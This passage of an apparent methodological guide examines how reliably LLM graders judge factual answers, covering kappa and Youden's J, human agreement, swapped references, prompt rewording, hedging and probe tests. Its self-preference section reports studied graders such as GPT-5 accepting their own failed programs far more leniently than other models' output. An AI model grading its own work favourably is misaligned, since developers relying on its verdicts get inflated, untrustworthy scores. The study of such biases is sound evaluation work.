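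EVOUNA's annotators labelled each response against the reference answer, even when they knew that the reference contained a factual error. One question asks where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, and the reference is Tulsa, Oklahoma. Two systems answered the East Side of town, which is true in the novel, but the annotators labelled both answers "incorrect". EVOUNA therefore tests whether a grader applies the reference as a person would, not whether it recognises true answers. This is why the annotators in the FactForm study, who looked up the facts, overturned so many of EVOUNA's labels.

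The table shows how often each grader agreed with the labels on Natural Questions. Text comparison means exact match for FiD, an older system that gives short answers, and containment for the other systems. The last column shows how often a second person agreed with the labels on a sample of 500 responses per system.

| Responses from | Text comparison | BERTScore | GPT-3.5 as grader | Second person |
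|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 89.7% | 75.1% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8% | 69.5% | 84.1% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT | 80.3% | 72.8% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 96.6% |
| Bing Chat | 82.3% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 95.5% |

GPT-3.5 graded FiD's short answers nearly as well as a person did, but it graded Bing Chat's long answers, which often contained extra information, poorly. It gave Bing Chat a score of 54.1 percent, the lowest of the five systems. Human graders gave Bing Chat 78 to 80 percent, which placed it first or second. The human score and rank vary because the paper reports two inconsistent sets of human scores. ChatGPT's accuracy, for example, is 73.0 percent in one table and 63.0 percent in another, so it is safer to recompute the exact ranking from the released labels.

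Wang and colleagues also tried asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, which raised its agreement with human labels from 69.5 to 80.4 percent on Bing Chat's answers but lowered it from 93.6 to 90.2 percent on FiD's. A developer who had tested the prompt on only one of these systems would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The graders are now obsolete, but this is still a reason to collect responses from several systems.

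### A worked example of kappa

Suppose that people and a grader have judged the same 200 responses:

| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 172 | 12 (lenient errors) | 184 |
| Grader: incorrect | 8 (strict errors) | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The grader agrees with the people on 180 of 200 responses, or 90 percent, but a program that marked every response correct would agree with them just as often.

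Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The people marked 90 percent of the responses correct and the grader marked 92 percent. If both had handed out verdicts at random at these rates, they would both have chosen "correct" for 0.90 × 0.92, or 82.8 percent, of the responses, and both chosen "incorrect" for 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.8 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 83.6 percent, and kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the grader covers:

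kappa = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

The program that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0. On a common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and those above 0.80 are almost perfect, but these boundaries are only conventions.

This grader's sensitivity is 172/180, or 95.6 percent, but its specificity is only 8/20, or 40 percent, so it accepts most wrong answers. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0.36.

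With only 20 incorrect responses in the sample, the specificity is also very uncertain. Its plausible range is about 22 to 61 percent, compared with 85 to 93 percent for overall agreement. Narrowing the specificity range to about ten points either side would take roughly 90 incorrect responses, which would mean labelling about 900 randomly chosen responses from this system. Adding responses from weaker systems requires less labelling, but their mistakes may be easier to spot.

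Refusals can make a grader look better than it is. If the sample also contained 200 responses of "I don't know" and the grader labelled them all as refusals, agreement would rise from 90 to 95 percent. If the developer then counted refusals as incorrect responses, specificity would rise from 40 to 94.5 percent, even though the grader would still accept 12 of the 20 false answers. Refusals therefore need their own row in the table.

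### Choosing between graders

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the share of responses that are correct. A grader with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity has a kappa of 0.90 if half of the responses are correct, but 0.63 if 95 percent of them are. Its J is 0.90 in both cases. A kappa measured on weak systems is therefore not comparable with one measured on strong systems.

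Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing graders by J, because the main use of a grader is to compare systems. The reason follows from the definition. A grader marks as correct a share of the right answers equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the wrong ones equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two gives:

reported score = (1 − specificity) + J × true accuracy

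The first term is the same for every system, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The gap between two systems therefore shrinks to J times its true size. The table compares the grader from the worked example, A, with a stricter grader, B, on two systems with true accuracies of 90 and 70 percent. The first two rows are for the 90 percent system.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
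| Agreement | 90% | 85.5% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Sensitivity | 95.6% | 85% |
| Specificity | 40% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Balanced error | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| Reported score, stronger system | 92% | 77.5% |
| Reported score, weaker system | 84.9% | 62.5% |
| Reported gap (true gap: 20 points) | 7.1 points | 15 points |

A agrees with the human labels more often than B, and it scores the stronger system almost correctly because that system gives few wrong answers for A to accept. But A shrinks the 20-point gap between the systems to 7 points, which the noise in a small benchmark could easily hide. B's scores are too low, but a developer who knows its error rates can correct them.

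Balanced error, the measure used to compare FactForm with eight other graders, equals (1 − J)/2, so it ranks graders in the same order as J. Balanced accuracy also gives this order. F1, which many papers report, is less dependable because it changes with the verdict the researcher treats as the target. For grader A, F1 is 0.95 if the target is "correct" and 0.44 if it is "incorrect".

J gives strict and lenient errors equal weight, which is wrong for a medical tool where accepting a false answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. Any report should therefore include sensitivity and specificity as well. The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both systems. That assumption can fail badly, as it did with GPT-3.5's verdicts on FiD and Bing Chat, and the only way to check it is to calculate the rates for each system separately.

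Correlation also misleads, because it measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical grader that scores responses about 0.3 points lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human scores could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45.

A steady bias of this kind may do no harm if a developer only wants to rank systems. Thakur and colleagues compared graders' rankings of nine systems on TriviaQA with the human ranking. They used Scott's pi to measure how well each grader agreed with humans. Pi is closely related to kappa and gives almost the same value in the worked example. Simple containment had a pi of only 0.64 and Mistral 7B 0.66, but their rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human ranking. Estimating the systems' scores accurately requires closer agreement. Graders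 with a pi above 0.80 came within 5 points of the human score.

Raw agreement limits how wrong a score can be, because each disagreement moves the score by at most one response. At 90 percent agreement, the score can be off by up to 10 points, which happens if every error is in the same direction. Thakur and colleagues report score errors of more than 10 points for graders with over 90 percent agreement. That is impossible on a single set of responses, so their agreement figures are probably averages over several systems.

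Running the grader twice on the same responses can also set a minimum for its error rate, without any new labels. If a grader with two possible verdicts contradicts itself on 12 of 200 responses, one of the two verdicts must be wrong each time. That makes at least 12 errors in 400 verdicts, so its average error rate is at least 3 percent. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the grader is accurate, since a program that accepts everything never contradicts itself. Repeating the run months later can also reveal that a company has changed the model behind its online service.

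### How closely people agree with one another

Human labels contain mistakes, so even a perfect grader would disagree with some of them. Suppose two people each mislabel 5 percent of responses at random, and half of the responses are correct. The two people would agree with each other 90.5 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.81. A perfect grader would agree with either of them 95 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.90. A grader whose kappa with a person matches the kappa between two people is therefore about as reliable as one more person, and a more reliable grader can score higher. A majority vote of three such people would cut the labels' error rate from 5 percent to 0.7 percent.

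Agreement between people varies a great deal with the questions and the instructions:

| Study | Questions | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TriviaQA | Kappa | 0.97–1.00 |
| Wang and colleagues | Natural Questions | Kappa | 0.86–0.92 |
| Ilia and Aziz | TriviaQA | Kappa | 0.88 |
| Ilia and Aziz | AmbigQA, ambiguous questions only | Kappa | 0.75 |
| Han and colleagues | Six mixed sets | Kappa | 0.80 |
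| Thakur and colleagues | TriviaQA | Scott's pi, each person against the majority | 0.96 |
| Chu and colleagues | Three multi-hop sets, after screening | Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure | 0.99 |

The highest agreement rates come from conditions that make agreement easier. Chu and colleagues had already removed a third of their questions as unsuitable, and their labellers could see the reference answer. Thakur and colleagues compared each person with a majority vote that included that person's own vote. When three people split two to one, one person disagrees with the majority, but two of the three pairs disagree. The 98.5 percent agreement with the majority that Thakur and colleagues found is therefore equivalent to about 97 percent agreement between two people.

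A kappa of 0.80 for a grader could be excellent on ambiguous questions but disappointing on TriviaQA. A published kappa is hard to judge unless the study also reports how well its human labellers agreed with each other.

*Judge's Verdict* compares how well grading models agree with people to how well people agree with one another. Its 1,994 items came from six sources, including HotpotQA, SQuAD and company documents, and three people scored each response as 0, 0.5 or 1. Han and colleagues calculated each grading model's kappa with each person and took the average. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of those agreed with individual people about as well as the people agreed with one another.

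Four models slightly exceeded the range that Han and colleagues considered typical of people. The highest kappa was 0.813, for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024. GPT-4.5 reached 0.806, GPT-4.1 0.792 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.768. Larger models were not always better. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.812, compared with 0.790 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Mixtral's lead is uncertain because it also generated some of the responses and may have graded its own more favourably.

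The number of models counted as "human-like" also depends on an arbitrary cutoff, so the kappas themselves are more informative than the categories. Han and colleagues accepted models within one standard deviation of the average human kappa, and they estimated that deviation from three values, one for each pair of people. A cutoff of 0.5 standard deviations would have lowered the total from 27 to 18, and a cutoff of 1.96 would have raised it to 33.

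### Checks that researchers skip or borrow

In a survey by Ilia and Aziz, only 14 of 61 papers tested a grader against human labels, which suggests that most studies skip this step. The survey covers one field and one archive, the ACL Anthology, so the share may differ elsewhere. In seven papers, Ilia and Aziz could not identify how the researchers had decided which responses were correct.

To measure how grading errors affect a comparison, they also ranked seven methods of estimating a model's confidence, first with human labels and then with automated graders. They used answers to 300 questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the method that was best by human labels had an average rank of 1.5 with good graders but 6.3, near the bottom, with poor ones. A grader's accuracy only roughly predicted how much it would distort the ranking, so they recommend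 checking the final comparison against human labels as well as the individual verdicts.

Some studies cite another paper's check instead of running their own. Li, Saparina and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, trained small models to answer questions about very long inputs, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade the HotpotQA answers. They took the grading prompt from a paper published in 2024 and cite its finding of 98 percent agreement with people. That paper is *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared a year before its publication at a conference. Its check differs from the new use in almost every respect except the prompt:

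| | Original check | HotpotQA study |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | ChatGPT | GPT-5-mini |
| Questions | Single facts, such as who wrote a book, generated from templates | Hard multi-hop questions |
| Responses | As short as possible, or "unsure" | Answers that often follow written reasoning |
| Share correct | At most 31% for any system | 40% to 93% |
| Responses checked by people | 840 | None reported |

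GPT-5-mini is newer and may well be a better grader than ChatGPT was in 2023, but the 98 percent figure is not evidence of that. The figure may also hide a substantial tendency to mark correct answers wrong. At 98 percent agreement, the grader made about 17 errors on the 840 answers. If 126 of the answers (15 percent) were correct and every error was a correct answer marked wrong, the grader accepted only 87 percent of the correct answers. On a system that is right half the time, the same grader would agree with people 93 percent of the time and report a score of 43 percent instead of 50. Sun and colleagues do not say how many errors were correct answers marked wrong and how many were wrong answers marked correct, so this remains possible. All eight worked examples in the prompt are also single-fact questions.

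Even a check on the right question set needs careful reading. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to grade answers to MuSiQue questions and reports a kappa of 0.84 with human labels on 200 examples. This would be a strong result for multi-hop grading, but the paper gives the same kappa and sample size for a second task, in which the model decides whether retrieved passages contain the fact needed for one step of a question.

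The paper's details all concern the second task. People and the model agreed on 92 percent of 200 examples, 100 from each class, and the model was stricter in 12 of the 16 disagreements. With evenly divided classes, chance agreement is 50 percent, so 92 percent agreement gives a kappa of exactly 0.84. The two tasks may have produced identical results, or the paper may describe one check twice. Until that is clear, the figure is weak evidence of how well the model grades final answers. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the answers it graded, which makes a separate check more important.

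A better example is *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about records of AI agents at work. It compared its grader, Qwen3-32B, with people and with four other models on the benchmark's own material. The comparison with people is essential because several models can make the same mistake.

Most projects have time for a small check against human labels. At a minute per response, two people can each label the same 200 responses in a little over three hours. In the HotpotQA study, labeling 100 responses from each of the two systems compared would have shown whether the grader was stricter with one than with the other.

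### When the answer is right and the reasoning is not

All the checks described so far concern the final answer, which can be right even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. To measure how often this happens, Chu and colleagues had three models answer the 866 screened questions, given all the necessary evidence, and had people examine every step. The final answer was correct in 81.4 percent of the responses, but the reasoning was reliable in only 73.7 percent, meaning that the evidence supported each step and the steps addressed the question and led to the answer given. At least 200 of the 2,114 correct answers, or about 9 percent, therefore came with faulty reasoning.

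A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. Asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that Norman Jewison, the director of *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and Nicole Holofcener in 1960, but then answered *Please Give*. "Incorrect" is the right verdict, but a developer who sees only the verdict won't know that the reasoning was sound until the last line.

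Checking each step against the evidence would not have caught this error either, because every step was true. Chu and colleagues tested three claim-checking methods, including a version of VeriScore, on 145 responses in which the evidence supported every step, but the steps pursued the wrong question, stopped too early or led to a different answer from the one given. They set cutoffs so that each method flagged at most 5 percent of the reliable chains, and none caught more than 11 percent of the 145. Checking whether the steps addressed the question caught 42 percent, and so did separately checking whether they led to the answer.

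People find reasoning harder to judge than final answers. The labellers' agreement (alpha) was 0.99 on whether the final answer was correct, but 0.73 on whether a step was sound and 0.74 on whether the reasoning addressed the question. Nearly a third of the responses went to the adjudicator. Anyone who tests a grader of reasoning can expect lower agreement, more disputes and a need for more labels.

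A plausible written chain of reasoning may not show what the answer depended on. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking questions that a model had answered correctly, deleting the passages or sentences that supported one of the steps, and asking again. If the model had needed that evidence, it should have failed. The table shows how often the models failed, averaged over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

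| Question set | Accuracy with all evidence | Correct answers lost when one step's evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 27.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 17.0% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 16.6% |

Deleting the same amount of irrelevant text barely changed accuracy, so the losses were due to the missing evidence. But in most cases the models did not need that evidence. They may have remembered the answer, found it elsewhere in the text or reached it in fewer steps. They may also have known the missing fact and combined it with the others, so a correct answer after the deletion does not prove that the model skipped a step.

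Tao and colleagues rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions to make each step necessary, using invented names and adding false trails that led to other answers. With all the evidence, the models answered 68.5 to 83.5 percent of the questions correctly. Removing one step's evidence eliminated 94.4 percent of their correct answers. On questions like these, a correct final answer is much better evidence that the system used every step, and the grader still only has to compare that answer with the reference.

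## Failures that a good average can hide

A grader can match human verdicts on 98 percent of a calibration set and still misjudge nearly every response of one kind, if the set contains few responses of that kind. To find such failures, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the reference answer or the wording of the prompt, and count how many verdicts change.

### Overruling the reference

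An LLM grader can judge a response by the reference in its prompt or by what it learned in training. The two usually agree, so an ordinary test does not show which one the grader follows. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made them disagree by replacing correct references with wrong answers. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and the science set SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. For example, theRAW reference for who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces Buffon with the answer to another question, such as Joyce John II, and a plausible swap replaces him with a believable wrong answer, such as the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

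A language model wrote a response to match each reference, and people checked the results. This gives four pairings:

| Reference | Response names | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon (original) | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon (original) | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann (swapped) | Lehmann | Correct |
| Lehmann (swapped) | Buffon | Incorrect |

The last two verdicts are right for a grader whose task is to compare the response with the reference, even though they are false as statements about football. Thirteen models graded the pairings with the original SimpleQA prompt. The table shows some results for random swaps on SciQ, where most graders did worst. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns apply to the swapped references.

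| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching responses accepted | Original answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
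| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |

With the original references, every grader in the table looks excellent. With the swapped references, GPT-4o accepted 14.0 percent of the responses that matched the reference and 14.5 percent of those that contradicted it. Its Youden's J was about zero, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a response matched.

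The small reasoning version of Qwen3 was not far from GPT-4o in accuracy, but its errors were mostly lenient, while GPT-4o's were mostly strict. Qwen3 accepted nearly all the responses that matched the swapped reference, but it also accepted 76 percent of the original answers, which contradicted that reference.

Several results suggest that the graders' own knowledge causes the problem. Accuracy hardly fell when the swapped reference was the wrong answer that the grader had given to the question. It fell more when the swapped name was famous than when it was obscure, and more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had given the right verdict directly but the wrong one after reasoning in writing. In all 50, the reasoning appealed to outside knowledge. In one, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle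 Book*, and the swapped reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the response repeated the reference, but marked the response wrong because the answer should be Shere Khan.

Random swaps exaggerate the practical risk, because few real references are as absurd as Bing Russell. Plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 99.1 to 77.1 percent on SciQ and from 98.0 to 89.6 percent on FreshQA. They resemble a common situation in which a fact has changed since the grader was trained and the reference reflects the change. On FreshQA, GPT-4o accepted 79.9 percent of the responses that matched a plausible swapped reference and rejected 99.3 percent of the original answers. Suppose a system answers 60 percent of questions about changed facts correctly and gives the old answer to the rest. At these rates, GPT-4o would score it at 48 percent. If one question in ten concerned a changed fact, these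 errors would lower the overall score by only about 1.2 points.

### Whether the failure is fundamental

Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current LLM graders and say that larger models and better prompts do not remove it. Some of their results support this. On SciQ, random swaps lowered the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 57.6 points and that of the 7-billion-parameter version by only 42.3. The next table shows how many points GPT-4o lost on SciQ with different prompts.

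| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction helped most with random swaps, but GPT-4o still lost 34 points. Reasoning improved results on plausible swaps but worsened them on random ones, perhaps because the model can generate more objections to an absurd reference.

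But other results in the same study contradict the general claim. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets with either kind of swap, and nothing on PopQA with plausible swaps. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B also lost far less than the ordinary version. With random swaps, it lost 7.2 points instead of 28.9 on NQ-Open, 13.8 instead of 49.3 on SciQ, and 3.8 instead of 28.4 on FreshQA. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model had a much smaller advantage over its ordinary version on SciQ, losing 40.0 points instead of 44.3.

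The failure is therefore common among older models but not inherent in LLM grading. Models trained to reason seem to resist it better, at least if they are large enough. But the two versions of Qwen3 differ in training as well as in whether they reason, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. The prompt tests covered only GPT-4o, and an explicit instruction might work better on a model that follows instructions more closely.

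Old graders remain in use because scores from a new grader could not be compared with earlier ones. SimpleQA Verified, for example, uses the same version of GPT-4.1 that Lee and colleagues tested. Conflicts should be rare on a benchmark with carefully checked references, but a developer should test the grader with swapped references before using it on questions about recent events.

### When the grader is right and the reference is wrong

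A grader can sometimes reach a better verdict by overruling a faulty reference answer than by following it. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a benchmark of memory in conversational agents, describes a question whose reference answer was inconsistent about the day of the week. One response said Saturday, which the conversation supported. Two people marked it wrong, while the LLM grader accepted it and pointed out the inconsistency.

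The right verdict is less clear when the question has two readings. For *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), researchers manually checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and the asker wanted to know who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The response stated that it took the question to be about the characters' names, and that the characters have none. The grader ignored the reference answer and accepted the response, which was reasonable but did not give that answer.

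Overruling a faulty reference distorts the measurement even when the grader is right, because the score then depends on the grader's knowledge. A grader is more likely to correct a faulty reference about a famous person than one about an obscure person, so two equally bad references can lead to different verdicts. A system trained on similar data to the grader gains an advantage, since the two may share outdated information. Scores can also change when the developer replaces the grader, even if the responses and references stay the same.

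Letting a grader overrule faulty references also has a limited benefit. With 1,000 questions and SimpleQA's estimated error rate of 3 percent, a grader that overruled every faulty reference could correct at most 30 verdicts for one system. Wrongly overruling 30 of the 970 sound references, or 3.1 percent, would cancel that gain.

It is better for the grader to follow the reference in its verdict and record possible errors in the reference in a separate field. A person can then check the flagged questions, correct any references that are wrong, and regrade every system's responses against the corrected list.

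### Changing the wording of the prompt

Two prompts can state nearly the same rules and still lead to different verdicts. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had a language model write four paraphrases of a prompt for rating correctness against a reference. One version calls the grader an expert evaluator, for example, and another calls it a precision answer checker. Five models used all five prompts to rate 1,000 items from each of HotpotQA, SQuAD v2 and NQ-Open, which draws its questions from Natural Questions. The models gave scores from 1 to 5 instead of verdicts, at a temperature close to zero.

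The study measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Here each prompt counts as a rater. If the five prompts give a response scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4, then four of the ten possible pairs agree, or 40 percent. The average of this percentage over all responses is the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the squared shares of each score. Suppose that half of all scores are 5, a fifth are 4, and a tenth each are 3, 2 and 1. Chance agreement is then 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.03, or 0.32. If the observed agreement is 64 percent, the calculation is:

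Fleiss' kappa = (0.64 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.47

This happens to be the average that Subasic and colleagues found for correctness. When they ran the same prompt five times on 100 samples per model, kappa was 0.89, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. The results differed greatly between models:

| Grader | Fleiss' kappa across five correctness prompts |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.85 |
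| GPT-4o | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.20 |

One of the five graders was almost as consistent across prompts as graders are with a single prompt. As with swapped references, the choice of model matters more than any general rule about LLM graders. The paper also reports that kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.24, but that result includes dialogue and summaries, where agreement was mostly lower.

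The 1-to-5 scale probably makes the problem look worse than correct-or-incorrect verdicts would. Fleiss' kappa in this form counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. In the example with scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4, all five prompts would accept the response if the cutoff were 4, but two would reject it if the cutoff were 5. The study did not test correct-or-incorrect verdicts on factual answers. On yes-or-no questions about dialogue, the default prompt gave the same answer as the majority of the five prompts 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 44.0 percent on tasks with a scale. But agreement by chance is much more likely with only two options, and after correcting for this, the yes-or-no tasks were no more consistent than the tasks with a scale.

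The prompts were not perfectly equivalent either. Four of the five tell the grader to check that the response contains no contradictions, but the third omits this instruction and mentions contradictions only in its description of the lowest score. The prompts also describe the middle scores differently. Three annotators compared the prompts in pairs and rated how closely they required the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects small differences in the rules, which a developer could easily introduce while trying only to improve a prompt's style.

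In a user study, ten people scored 650 items using the same sets of paraphrased instructions. Their Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.80, well above the graders' 0.47 and slightly below gpt-oss-120B's 0.85. But two other such measures of the same scores were 0.71 and 0.63, and the human average covers several tasks, so the size of the gap between people and the graders is uncertain.

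Rewording the grader's prompt can also change which system looks best. Subasic and colleagues used one grader to rank four systems on SQuAD v2 with each of the five prompts. GPT-4o's rank ranged from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus's from first to last. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.18, where 1 means the same order. Each ranking used only 100 responses, so a few changed scores could reverse the order of two similar systems.

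Combining the scores from the prompts gave results closer to human ratings, but the only evidence comes from three datasets that do not test factual questions. The table shows the correlation with human scores. The last column includes only scores that more than half of the prompts produced.

| Dataset | Default prompt | Average of five prompts | More than half agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
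| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The last column overstates the benefit because it leaves out the cases on which the prompts disagreed most. On tasks with a scale, 41 percent of cases had no majority. The average covers every case and gained 0.05 to 0.12, but required five times as many calls. Subasic and colleagues also trained a small model to predict which cases needed more than one prompt, which reduced the number of calls from five per case to about two on average. They did not compare these methods with running one prompt several times, so some of the gain may come from repetition rather than varied wording.

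An easier precaution is to settle on the grader's prompt before grading any of the systems being compared. Otherwise, a developer who tries several wordings may choose the one that favours their own system, even without meaning to.

### Hedged answers and long answers

SimpleQA's rules require graders to accept correct answers that are hedged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether graders do this, using 2,000 human-labelled responses from EVOUNA, half by GPT-4 and half by Bing Chat. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the answers, and people checked the new versions. Five models then graded the responses with the reference answer in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's 844 correct responses that each grader accepted.

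| Grader | Original response | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 |

Hedges had almost no effect on people's judgments. Separate groups of annotators judged 100 responses with and without hedges, and their accuracy was 87.0 percent with hedges and 87.3 percent without. Phrases that expressed confidence also had little effect on GPT-4o, which accepted 91.2 percent of the correct responses that contained them.

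Hedging also made GPT-4o reject more of GPT-4's incorrect responses, 88.6 percent with a hedge compared with 82.1 percent without one. Someone who tested the grader only on incorrect responses would conclude that hedges improve it. For all 1,000 of GPT-4's responses, these rates give a score of 81 percent without hedges and 64 percent with them, although people judged 84.4 percent correct. A developer who trained a model to admit uncertainty could see its score fall by 17 points without any loss of knowledge.

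This happened even though every grader had a reference answer. GPT-4o was much more sensitive than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so the effect did not depend simply on a model's size or age. Changing the prompt helped but did not solve the problem. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not show how current graders behave, but the test is easy to repeat.

Length is a better-known bias, but much of the evidence comes from tests in which a grader picks the better of two responses rather than marking each one correct or incorrect. On factual questions, the clearest case is GPT-3.5's low score for Bing Chat's long answers in EVOUNA, where the prompt again included a reference. The hedging study allows a rough check of later models because it includes Bing Chat's responses without hedges. GPT-4o accepted 88.9 percent of Bing Chat's correct responses and 92.7 percent of GPT-4's. For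 GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B as graders, the two rates differed by no more than about a point. Later graders therefore seem to handle these answers much better, although the responses also differ in ways other than length.

### Preference for a model's own answers

A grader may be too lenient with responses it wrote itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on questions with objective answers. They had 12 models write programs for 177 coding problems, then asked the same models whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. They ran the programs to get the correct answers. They then divided each grader's rate of lenient errors on its own failures by its average rate on the failures of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no preference.

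GPT-5 was the most accurate grader, right 97 percent of the time, but its ratio was 20. The ratio was 6.0 for gpt-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemma 3 27B showed no clear preference, with a ratio of 1.03. The bias depends on the task as well as the model. On a second set of tests, which checked simple instructions such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was only 1.5, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2.5.

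A grader can have a ratio of 20 and still be highly accurate, because failures may be rare and the usual error rate low. Suppose two systems each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, and the grader accepts 1 percent of one system's wrong answers and 20 percent of the other's. If it rejects no correct answers, it will report scores of 80.2 and 84 percent. The grader's overall accuracy would be 97.9 percent, but its scores would differ by nearly four points for two equally accurate systems.

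These were tests of code and instructions, so the ratios should not be applied to factual answers, but the mechanism may be the same. A model that makes a mistake when answering a problem is likely to repeat it when grading, which would look like favouritism even if the model could not identify its own output. For factual questions, a reference should remove much of this shared error, as the results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest, but not a bias toward familiar wording.

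Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference on the instruction tests but did not eliminate it. The quality of the models mattered more than the variety of families. If a benchmark compares only a few systems, it is simpler to choose a grader from a family that is not being tested.

### A short set of probe tests

A probe test changes a response, a reference or a prompt in a known way and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND that generates such tests for any LLM grader. The software can reverse the meaning of a response, change only its layout, paraphrase it, lengthen or shorten it, or submit an exact copy. A person can then accept, edit or reject each new version before it goes to the grader.

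The published results do not show which graders are reliable on factual questions. They cover harmful requests, student essays and AI agents, and most tests use only about ten original items. If a grader passes on eight of ten items, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 94 percent. A probe also needs a baseline. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the graders gave the expected verdict on only 68 percent of exact copies, compared with 50 to 62 percent of responses with a changed layout. The changed layout therefore probably did not cause most of the failures on the layout tests.

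The tests below include RAND's probes, adapted to factual questions, and others for the failures described above. The examples use the Weghorst question from SimpleQA.

| Probe | Example | Expected result | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Grade the same response again | Same verdict | Lower the temperature or use several runs |
| Changed fact | Replace "Weghorst" with "Gakpo" in the response | Incorrect | Use a stronger grader |
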